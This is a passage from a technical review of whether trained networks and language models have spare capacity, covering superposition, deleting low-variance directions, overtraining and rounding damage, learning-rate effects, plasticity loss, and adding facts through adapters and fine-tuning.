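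The linear and nonlinear counts can also move in opposite directions. In most of the models in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), the TwoNN estimate fell from the early to the late layers while the effective rank rose. The linear count is more relevant to how many dimensions are free, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the stream's numbers. However, it still measures how much the activations vary, not how much of that variation the model uses.

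### Variance is a poor guide to use

The linear count changes a great deal during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of the last layer, computed from variances, in the OLMo-2 and Pythia families. The rank collapsed during the first steps of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as the variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so a shrinking rank doesn't mean that the model is becoming less capable. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

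They then deleted directions from the representations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% correctly both before and after losing its 50 highest-variance directions. With only those 50, it scored 30.8%, not far above guessing. The five other models gave similar results, so most of what the models needed for this test was in the lower-variance directions. Multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and the highest-variance directions may well matter for other tasks.

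A feature can have low variance and still matter, for example because it is rarely on. Suppose a feature such as "this text is in Basque" is 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.0001, while a feature that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25. If removing the rare feature raises the loss by 5 nats on each token where it is on, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats per token. The variance and the change in average loss are both too small to show that the model needs the feature.

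### Superposition

Rare features also don't each need their own dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together. When they were rarely active, a network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

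In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is on, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, each gives a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, between them, gives 0.62. The same steps then leave only feature 2, which was not on. Superposition causes this interference, which is tolerable only if such combinations are rare.

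There is far more room in high dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 50 features with random directions are on at once, their combined interference with any other feature is about √50/64, or 0.11, so noise would rarely push a reading past a threshold of 0.5. The interference depends on how many features are on at the same time, and not directly on how many the model can represent, so there can be many more features than dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that features that are often on, important or in need of high accuracy tend to get cleaner directions. (*Toy Models of Superposition* also found that networks can carry out some computations on features while they are in superposition.)

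Superposition makes it hard to measure spare room by counting free dimensions. A residual stream can have variance in all of its dimensions and still represent another rare feature, with a little more noise for the others. The remaining room therefore depends on how much more interference can be added before the loss rises too much.

### Deleting the quiet directions

Deleting low-variance directions is a direct way to test whether they matter, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) did this throughout whole models. The method rotates the residual stream so that its axes are the principal components, then removes the axes with the least variance, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation alone leaves the model computing exactly the same function, because the matrices on either side can absorb it. It also preserves the length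 of each vector, so it doesn't interfere with the normalization step, which scales every vector to a fixed length before it enters a layer.

The rotation is essential. Without it, deleting just a few of the original axes, those with the smallest values, ruined the model. Each block also needed its own rotation, because the principal components changed from one block to the next. A direction with little variance at one layer may have much more at another, which matters for any signal that has to cross several layers.

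The table gives the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, in nats per token, calculated from their results without any retraining.

| Share of directions deleted | OPT 6.7B | OPT 66B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.194 | 0.247 |
| 25% | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.280 | 0.326 |
| 30% | 0.142 | 0.054 | 0.395 | 0.419 |

Urdshals and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5, which allows 30% of the directions to be deleted from each of the four models. At a tolerance of 0.01, about 10% can be deleted from the OPT models, but deleting the same share from the Llama-2 models raises the loss by seven to ten times the tolerance. The damage looks smaller when measured by test scores. With a quarter of its directions deleted, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its accuracy on a group of common benchmarks, although its loss had risen by 0.326 nats.

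These figures are hard to reconcile with those for Llama 3.1 8B, where deleting just over 3% of the directions at a single layer may have increased the loss by around 0.09 nats. Both the models and the methods differ. Ashkboos and colleagues chose their components after normalization, which keeps the massive activations in the data but stops them from dominating. Wang and colleagues excluded extreme vectors when choosing theirs, so they may have cut directions that the attention sinks depend on.

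*SliceGPT* may also underestimate how many directions can be deleted, because it chooses them by their variance rather than by their effect on the loss. Or it may overestimate the number, because it used Wikipedia text both to choose the directions and to measure the loss, which would hide damage to the model's performance on programming or on other languages.

### A test for free dimensions

Deleting a direction without harm shows only that the model can do without it. To show that the direction can hold something new, researchers would have to write an unrelated signal along it, then check that a later layer can still read the signal and that the loss stays within the tolerance on many kinds of text, including rare ones.

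A direction that passes the deletion test can still fail this one. It may carry little signal because no layer writes to it, while later layers still react strongly to anything that appears there. Normalization also holds the whole vector to a fixed length, so adding a perpendicular signal half as long as the existing vector shrinks everything else in the stream by about 11%, even if no layer reads the new signal. A much weaker signal avoids this problem but might be lost in the interference from other features.

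## Does training on far more data fill a network up?

For a fixed amount of computation, a language model reaches its lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often go far beyond this ratio, a practice called overtraining, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

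A model doesn't have to store all the text it learns from. Once it has learned that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", reading the phrase a thousand more times adds almost nothing to its weights. So this model isn't necessarily full, although its training text is nearly 2,000 times as large as what it can store. A compute-optimal training set of 160 billion tokens would also be about 20 times too large to store, yet about 1 bit per parameter was enough to describe compute-optimal models.

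Heavy training could fill a network up, but it could also make it fragile or hard to change. A network is full if it can't take on new content without losing some of the old. It is fragile if small changes to its weights raise its loss a lot, and hard to change if further training improves it only slowly. Most experiments on overtraining measure how fragile a network is or how hard it is to change, which may or may not indicate how full it is.

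### Rounding does more damage after longer training

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, up to almost 900 tokens per parameter. They then rounded the weights of the 16-bit models to fewer bits and measured how much the loss rose. The rise followed

*δ* = *C* · (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) · e^(−*P*/*c*),

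where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits left per weight. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponents *a* and *b* came out similar, so the damage depends mostly on the number of tokens per parameter. With enough training and coarse enough rounding, more data made the rounded model worse, because the extra damage outweighed what the model had gained. At 8 bits this would take an unrealistic amount of data.

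Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data may compress more information into its weights, so that rounding destroys more of it. But one of their other results doesn't fit this idea well. They also trained models in low precision and found that a network with *N* weights of *P* bits performs like a full-precision network with only

*N* · (1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*))

weights, where *γ* is another fitted constant. A model trained this way has less capacity, so it should fill up sooner and suffer more from later rounding. In fact it suffers less, because it has already adapted to rounding errors during training.

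Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about data in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They rounded the weights of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints saved after up to 206 billion training tokens. In their fit, the increase in loss from rounding more than triples with ten times as many tokens and falls by about 40% with ten times as many parameters. They propose using this increase to judge whether a model is fully trained. By this standard, a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2, and one with 405 billion would need nearly 50 trillion.

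They point out that Pythia's weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, so rounding changes the late weights more than recent training did. However, the learning rate falls during these training runs, which makes the training steps smaller. That alone would make the late changes small, however much the model had stored.

Even without this problem, we can't tell from rounding damage how many directions in weight space a network uses. Suppose the loss is parabolic around the trained weights, and rounding adds independent noise with variance *s*² to every weight. The loss then rises on average by ½*s*² times the sum of the curvatures. That sum is 1,000 for a network with a curvature of 1 in all of its 1,000 directions, and also for one with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0 in the other 990. Rounding therefore does the same average damage to both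 networks, even though the second has 990 free directions.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on science questions, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller one.

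Springer and colleagues note that checkpoints from a single run also differ in their learning rate. They therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both still did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each of the 30-million-parameter models helped, but very long pretraining still led to some decline on five of the six tasks.

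They also prove that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If the network's matrices have *d* rows and columns, and we add noise with variance *γ*² to every weight, learning a feature of strength *σ* changes the noisy network's loss by at least

(2*dγ*² − *σ*) · *σ*.

The *σ*² part is how much learning the feature lowers the loss, and the rest is the added noise damage. If 2*dγ*² = 2, a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 25 and adds 10 in noise damage, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 but adds 2 in noise damage, which leaves the network worse off. Past a certain point, further training therefore makes the noisy network worse. The network becomes more fragile because each feature it learns adds to the damage noise can do. It doesn't run out of space, because it has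 enough room for every feature from the start.

### Slower learning in a second stage

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how hard models are to change. In more than 450 runs, they trained models on web text and then either continued on code or mathematics, or enlarged the network and continued on the same kind of text. With *D*₁ tokens in the first stage and *D*₂ in the second, the final loss was close to

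*L* = *A* · *D*₁^(−*a*) · *D*₂^(−*b* + *c* log *D*₁) + *E*.

After a longer first stage, each further increase in second-stage data has a smaller effect. This formula fitted better than ones without the log *D*₁ term, even when the second stage started from checkpoints saved before the learning rate fell, so the fall in the learning rate can't fully explain the slowdown.

Some slowdown would happen even in a network with unlimited room. If pretraining on web text is worth 10 billion tokens of code, then going from 1 billion to 10 billion real tokens of code raises the total from 11 to 20 billion, which is less than double. This effect can shrink the benefit of pretraining but can't make pretraining harmful. Under the formula, however, models with a shorter first stage should eventually end up ahead. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in a small model at up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter,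 but the differences were too small to distinguish from random variation.

Liew and Kato did find that enlarged models were at a disadvantage. They built a billion-parameter model by copying the layers of one half that size, and with enough further training a new billion-parameter model overtook it. Lack of room is an unlikely explanation, since the copying had just doubled the number of layers, and the slowdown was stronger in enlarged models than in those that only switched to new data. They also saw larger gradients in the second stage of training when the first had been longer, and suggest that heavily trained models start the second stage in a steep region of the loss, which makes further training difficult.

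### A bottleneck at the output

A small network can also run out of room at its output. The scores for tens of thousands of tokens all come from the *h* numbers in the residual stream, so they can vary in at most *h* independent ways. Suppose *h* = 1, so the residual stream holds a single number *x*, and three tokens have output weights of −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −*x*, 0 and *x*, and no value of *x* makes the middle token the most likely one.

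Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, attribute the decline of some small models late in training to this bottleneck. They found it tends to affect models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions. Adding weights elsewhere in the network doesn't remove the limit. Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, is well above this range, but the smallest models in the overtraining experiments are probably within it.

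### The learning rate as the cause

Most training runs lower the learning rate, either gradually or in a short phase at the end. This can make a network more sensitive to rounding its weights, even if it has plenty of spare capacity. In a direction with curvature *e*, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *ηe*. If *e* is greater than 2/*η*, the distance grows with every step, so training can't settle there. Lowering *η* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 20 to 200, which lets the network settle into narrower valleys, where the same rounding error raises the loss more.

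Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, note that there is no definitive proof that the same rule holds for language models, which train on random batches and usually with the optimizer Adam. But the timing of rounding damage fits the rule. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured this damage throughout the training of openly released models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of them, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. After an early rise, the damage stayed roughly constant for the rest of this phase, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. By the formula that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to Pythia, the damage should have more than tripled between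 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and branched off shorter runs, each with its own decay phase, at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. All branches ended with similar damage, although it rose slightly during the constant phase. They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original cosine schedule, the damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a decay phase, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in one with 160 million.

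Further training can even make a model more robust to rounding. After pretraining, SmolLM3 trained on longer contexts, which reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding. The next stage, aimed at reasoning, increased the damage sharply, and it fell again during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The released model is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and rounding harms it less than it harms either of them. A network's free space is unlikely to rise and fall like this, or to grow when two sets of weights are averaged.

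Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern with random noise in place of rounding. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, the amount of general ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They caution that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the falling rate was the cause. (The rise in the estimated LLC during Pythia's training is also hard to interpret, because Pythia's learning rate was falling at the time.)

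### Changing the learning rate at a fixed token count

A better test changes the learning rate and keeps the amount of data the same. If models become fragile because they have stored more, two models trained on the same text to the same loss should be about equally fragile. If the learning rate is the cause, the model that kept a higher rate should be more robust.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens with and without learning rate decay. Without decay, the loss was 0.048 higher than with the best decay schedule, but the average test score after fine-tuning was 0.7 points higher. In a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, the loss was 0.127 higher without decay and the score was 1.1 points higher. The sum of the curvatures in a billion-parameter model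 was two to three times as large with decay as without.

These results fit the learning-rate explanation, but they don't rule out the other one. The models without decay had a higher loss, so they may have learned less and had more room left.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by comparing models with the same pretraining loss. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions where nearby weights also give a low loss.

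Their main models had 60 million parameters and trained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. The SAM models consistently forgot less than those trained with the standard optimizer when both had the same pretraining loss and were fine-tuned to the same level on the new task. At the largest token counts, 4-bit rounding did a third to a half as much damage to the SAM models. Higher learning rates and shorter decay phases also helped, even when they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues likewise compared two learning rates that led to a similar loss and found that rounding did less damage to the model trained at the higher rate.

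Watts and colleagues then tried SAM on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They used it only for a final 50 billion, little more than 1% of the total. The model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for one that finished with the standard optimizer. But it lost 40% less performance when its weights were rounded to 4 bits, and 22–35% less when it was fine-tuned on three of four datasets. It showed no improvement on the fourth, a collection of texts about music. If the standard model was fragile because its weights were full, it is hard to see how such a short change in training could have helped so much while barely lowering the benchmark score.

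The learning rate used for fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four billion-parameter models at different rates and found that, at the same loss on the fine-tuning data, higher rates led to a greater loss of general ability. If new content pushed out old content for lack of room, the loss of ability should depend mainly on how much a model had learned, and less on the size of its training steps.

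### What the number of tokens still explains

The learning rate doesn't explain all of the increase in fragility. With the standard optimizer, Watts and colleagues' models kept becoming more fragile between 12 and 192 billion tokens. The curvature in the direction of fine-tuning also rose under SAM, but more slowly. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw no such growth in their 160-million-parameter models after decay, but those experiments stopped at 625 tokens per parameter, about a fifth of the highest ratio for the 60-million-parameter models.

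Even these results don't isolate the effect of more data. In one of Watts and colleagues' schedules, the learning rate decays over the last 10% of training, which is 1.2 billion tokens in a run of 12 billion and 19 billion in a run of 192 billion. The longer run therefore also has far more time to settle into a narrow valley. Springer and colleagues' small models have the same problem, because every run ended at a learning rate of zero but the longer ones spent more steps close to it. A cleaner experiment would use the same number of decay steps after constant phases of different lengths, and train on up to several thousand tokens per parameter.

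### Can we tell whether a heavily trained model is full?

Rounding the weights can do two or three times as much harm to one model as to another with the same number of parameters, the same amount of training data and the same loss. This is fairly good evidence that rounding damage is a poor measure of how much capacity a model has used, although it does show how precisely the weights need to be stored.

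What makes a model hard to change is less clear. The slowdown that Liew and Kato measured appears even when the learning rate doesn't fall, and it gets stronger when the network is enlarged, so neither a falling learning rate nor a lack of room explains all of it. Fragile models also aren't necessarily slow to learn. Rofin and colleagues describe the sharper, later checkpoints as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones.

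It is still unclear whether any of these models is full. OLMo-1B was still improving at 3,000 tokens per parameter, but it may have been overwriting less useful content to make room. To find out, researchers could take checkpoints with different amounts of training, train each one on a mixture of random strings and its original text, and count how many bits it stores before its loss on the original text rises by, say, 0.01. They would need to use the same learning rate for every checkpoint and start from checkpoints saved before the decay phase. Otherwise, a fragile model could look full because the new training damaged what it had already learned.

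## Is capacity that can be compressed away free for something new?

A model can lose half its bits without performing worse and still not have half its capacity free. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could do without half the bits in each weight even when they had hardly any room for more facts.

A model is compressible if a shorter description of it gives about the same loss. This shows only that what it has learned would fit into less space. The network has spare capacity if, at its full size, another setting of its weights would keep the old loss and also store something new. That capacity is useful only if training can find such a setting.

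### Copies that cancel noise

Suppose a network calculates the same quantity in ten places, each with an independent random error, and averages the results. Deleting one copy increases the typical error of the average by about 5%, while deleting nine copies makes it more than three times as large. If that much error is tolerated, all nine copies seem unnecessary, but overwriting them would still reduce accuracy.

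Trained image classifiers contain copies of this kind. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) examined random groups of neurons from a network's last hidden layer. In a wide enough network, any large enough group could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining differences looked like independent noise. The paper calls such groups clones. Wider networks have more clones, and according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), they are more accurate because they average over more of them. Each additional clone helps less, so a very wide layer could probably lose many of them with only a small drop in accuracy.

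### Width as an aid to search

A network may need far more weights to learn a solution than to represent it. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their values before training, and trained the smaller network. They repeated this many times, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time.

Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to classify MNIST digits. When they kept only 21% of the weights and retrained them from their original starting values, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% of the weights, it still did about as well as the full network. When they gave the 21% new random starting values instead, training took about 2.5 times as long as with the original ones, and the network was half a percentage point less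 accurate.

They call the successful subnetworks winning tickets, because their starting weights happen to suit the task. They also conjecture, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. If so, the weights left over from one task may be enough to store another task but too few to learn it. Suppose every task takes up 20% of the weights, but training succeeds only if at least 60% are free. Five tasks would fit, but after the third only 40% of the weights are free, so the network can't learn a fourth.

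Later work showed that the initial draw of weights isn't the whole explanation. In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin had found tickets at high learning rates only if they raised the rate gradually at the start. Frankle and other co-authors then found that larger networks did better when the weights were reset to values from early in training than to their initial values. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists two other relevant follow-ups. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) obtained accurate networks by pruning randomly weighted ones. Evci and colleagues (2020), in *Rigging the Lottery*, kept networks sparse throughout training but let training move the connections. Their method suggests that training can succeed with few weights if it can change where they are. Weights left over from an earlier task can't be moved as freely, because that task already occupies some of the places.

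### Room that training doesn't reach

A ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every training example outputs zero on all of them. Deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those examples, so a compression method would remove its weights as surplus. But small changes to those weights don't affect the loss either, so gradient descent doesn't update them and the neuron stays inactive.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. On the early tasks, the classifiers labelled up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear classifier, or did worse, although the tasks were no harder. The researchers call this loss of plasticity. In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned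 100 classes, five at a time, while still training on the earlier ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained on all the classes from scratch, and more and more of its neurons were almost never active.

The capacity was still there, because modest changes to the training method made it usable again. One of them, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small share of the least-used neurons to random weights. It kept the first kind of network learning through thousands of tasks, and a penalty on large weights also worked.

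In language models the effect seems to be much weaker. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time. After every round of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. All the models eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters delays the start of this slowdown by a factor of about 1.8. They describe the loss of plasticity as relatively small, and the effect of the language used just before the test often obscured it.

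The three smallest models also slowed down when they trained on a fixed mixture of the languages, so the slowdown doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Inactive neurons can't fully explain the loss of plasticity. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of neurons had become nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity even though its share of such neurons didn't grow. Extrapolating the fit to a billion parameters gives an onset of 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where Springer and colleagues saw fine-tuning get worse, but the largest model in the fit has only a third of a billion parameters.

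Training can also store the same information in a network more than once. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, gave every token up to eight ID numbers, as if the same English text came in up to eight alphabets. Unless a model learns that the alphabets correspond, it has to learn English separately in each. In models with 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, the final loss rose with the number of alphabets. For a model with 14.7 million parameters, it was 3.93 nats with one alphabet, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four. A second alphabet containing only random tokens didn't slow the learning of English, so the increase in loss seems to come from learning the same structure twice.

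This duplication is avoidable. When all the alphabets started with identical embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), the model did as well as with a single alphabet. Howe and Wingate also took a trained one-alphabet model and copied its embeddings for the other alphabets. The model recovered from the change after 2% of the original number of training steps. The same network can therefore handle every alphabet almost as well as it handles one, but ordinary training from a random start didn't produce such a solution. Adding translations between alphabets usually didn't help either, even though the models learned to translate almost perfectly. It did help with eight alphabets.

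Howe and Wingate report a similar problem when a network learns the same facts in two formats. After learning biographies of 15,000 invented people, a network with 35 million parameters recalled 83.8% of the facts. When they added the same facts as questions and answers, biography recall fell to 18.8%, or to 51.5% if the two formats used separate alphabets. They interpret this as competition for capacity, but the network is unlikely to have run out of storage. If each person's facts contain about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the total is about 0.7 million bits, or 1% of what 35 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each. So the formats probably interfered with each other in some other way.

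### What a short copy leaves out

Researchers usually judge a compressed copy by its average loss. This barely rises if the copy lacks a response that the original needs on very few tokens, as with the feature for Basque text. If the test data never include the input that triggers the response, the average doesn't change at all.

Pruned image classifiers show this kind of hidden damage. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) found that pruning also harms accuracy much more for some groups in the data than for others, and traced this to differences between the groups in the gradient and curvature of the loss.

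A short copy therefore puts an upper limit on how many bits the model's average behavior requires, but it provides little evidence about what else the original does. Some of the bits that compression removed may have encoded responses to rare inputs. A good average score for the copy can't rule out such responses, but that doesn't show that a given model has them or that they take up much space.

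The same problem affects any measure of spare capacity that relies on average loss. Such a measure counts the space holding a rarely needed fact as spare, because overwriting the fact barely raises the loss. Anyone who wants to keep that fact has to test for it separately.

### New tasks in pruned weights

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) tested whether a network can use its pruned weights to learn new tasks. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, set 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, and retrained the rest to recover most of the lost accuracy. They then froze the surviving weights and trained the zeroed ones on a new dataset. Pruning 75% of these weights made room for the next task. After two new tasks, 42% of the network's weights were still free for a third.

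The table shows the percentage of images that the networks misclassified. In the first column of results, the original network stays unchanged and only a new output layer is trained for each new task.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

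Much of the capacity freed by pruning could be used for new tasks, though error on ImageNet rose by about 2.5 percentage points. The freed capacity could also hold a large task. On a dataset of 1.8 million pictures of places, the error was 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network.

But the network can't perform all the tasks at once. Before it classifies an ImageNet picture, it has to set the weights of all later tasks to zero, because they would interfere with the answer. Recording which weights belong to which task also takes up to 2 bits per weight for four tasks. And the new tasks build on the frozen ImageNet weights, so the network had less to learn for them than an untrained network would have.

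Language models can use a similar switch. Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, analyse a method that gives each memorised text its own low-rank adapter and switches on the one that fits the prompt. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores any help from the pretrained weights, an adapter on one matrix near the output can store a sequence of about

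*NR* / (2 ln(*M*/*N*))

tokens, where *N* is the width of the matrix's output, *R* the adapter's rank and *M* the size of the vocabulary. For a width of 800, a rank of 2 and a vocabulary of 128,256, that is about 160 tokens. Because each adapter adds parameters of its own, this says little about how much room the original weights have.

### New facts in a language model

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested how adding facts without a switch affected a model's older abilities. They trained rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 3,000 facts unknown to the model. The model learned 98% of the largest set, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.7% to 57.9%.

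The damage didn't increase steadily with the number of facts. MMLU accuracy was 61.5% after training on ten new facts but 66.3% after a hundred. The model trained on ten facts often gave the same few answers to unrelated questions. One of them, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times.

Lack of room can't explain this. Even if each answer picks one of a million possibilities, 3,000 facts contain only about 60,000 bits. The adapter has roughly 1.8 million parameters, enough for millions of bits at the rates in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. The damage also depended on the mix of training data. When Pletenev and colleagues added one fact the model already knew for each of the 3,000 new ones, MMLU accuracy was 62.3% instead of 57.9%, although the model learned only 92% of the new facts.

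More recent studies also suggest that much of the damage comes from how new content is written into the model. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tested ways of adding visual knowledge to models that handle images and text. Most kinds of fine-tuning reduced general ability to some degree, while editing methods that make small, targeted changes left it almost intact. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) found that deleting most of a finished fine-tuning update reduced forgetting, with little effect on the new task. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found a limit on how much an adapter can learn, but the limit rose with the adapter's rank, so it seems to come from the adapter rather than the underlying model.

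Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, came closer to measuring how much room the model itself has. They had the original model generate text, then penalised the model during fine-tuning for changing its predictions on that text. With this penalty, a 205-million-parameter model improved on mathematical text with very little damage to its predictions on general text. The penalty also prevented nearly all forgetting when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware description language. A model can therefore forget a lot in ordinary fine-tuning even when it has room for both old and new content.

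The penalty was not enough for a small model that had been trained for a very long time. Marek and colleagues compared two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could do so only by getting worse at English. Models of this size trained on both languages from the start also couldn't reach a low loss on both, so the trade-off isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning.

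This is better evidence of a full network than damage from rounding, because the penalty protected the old content while the model learned the new. But it doesn't show that the weights had run out of storage. A model this small is probably narrow enough to suffer from the output bottleneck, which could also force a trade-off between two languages. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used model size and loss as proxies for capacity and didn't measure the stored information.

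### The measurement that would settle it

The random-string test for overtrained checkpoints, which counts the bits a model can store before its original loss rises too far, would also work here. Researchers could add a penalty like Marek and colleagues', count the bits with Morris and colleagues' method, and repeat the test with several limits on the rise in loss, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 nats per token. Plotting the bits stored against the limits would show how much spare capacity the model has at each limit.

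The random strings should begin with a special marker. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a random string that contains only 704, because it assigns higher probability to tokens that follow the patterns of normal text. Training has to remove this bias before the count can show any storage. With a marker, training could remove it for the random strings alone. But the marker would also let the model process the random strings differently from ordinary text, so a second experiment should mix the random content into ordinary text without a marker and measure how much room is left.

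The curve would test the simplest estimate of spare capacity. A compute-optimal model can be described in about 1 bit per parameter and could memorise about 3.6, so the estimate is the difference, 2.6 bits per parameter. If a billion-parameter model could store another 2.6 billion random bits while its loss rose by less than 0.01, this estimate would be about right. If it could store only 100 million, most of the supposed surplus would be unusable at that tolerance, though a better training method might let it store more. The experiment would also need a separate check on rare inputs, and it would measure only room for stored data, which may differ from room for new computations.

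No published study appears to have plotted this curve. The adapter experiments stored random strings in pretrained models but don't report the resulting loss on ordinary text. Marek and colleagues plotted the loss on new text against the loss on old text but didn't count stored bits. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained an extra output module on random labels while the rest of an image classifier learned the true ones. The module's accuracy on the random labels shows how well the network's features distinguish individual images, not how many extra bits the weights could hold.

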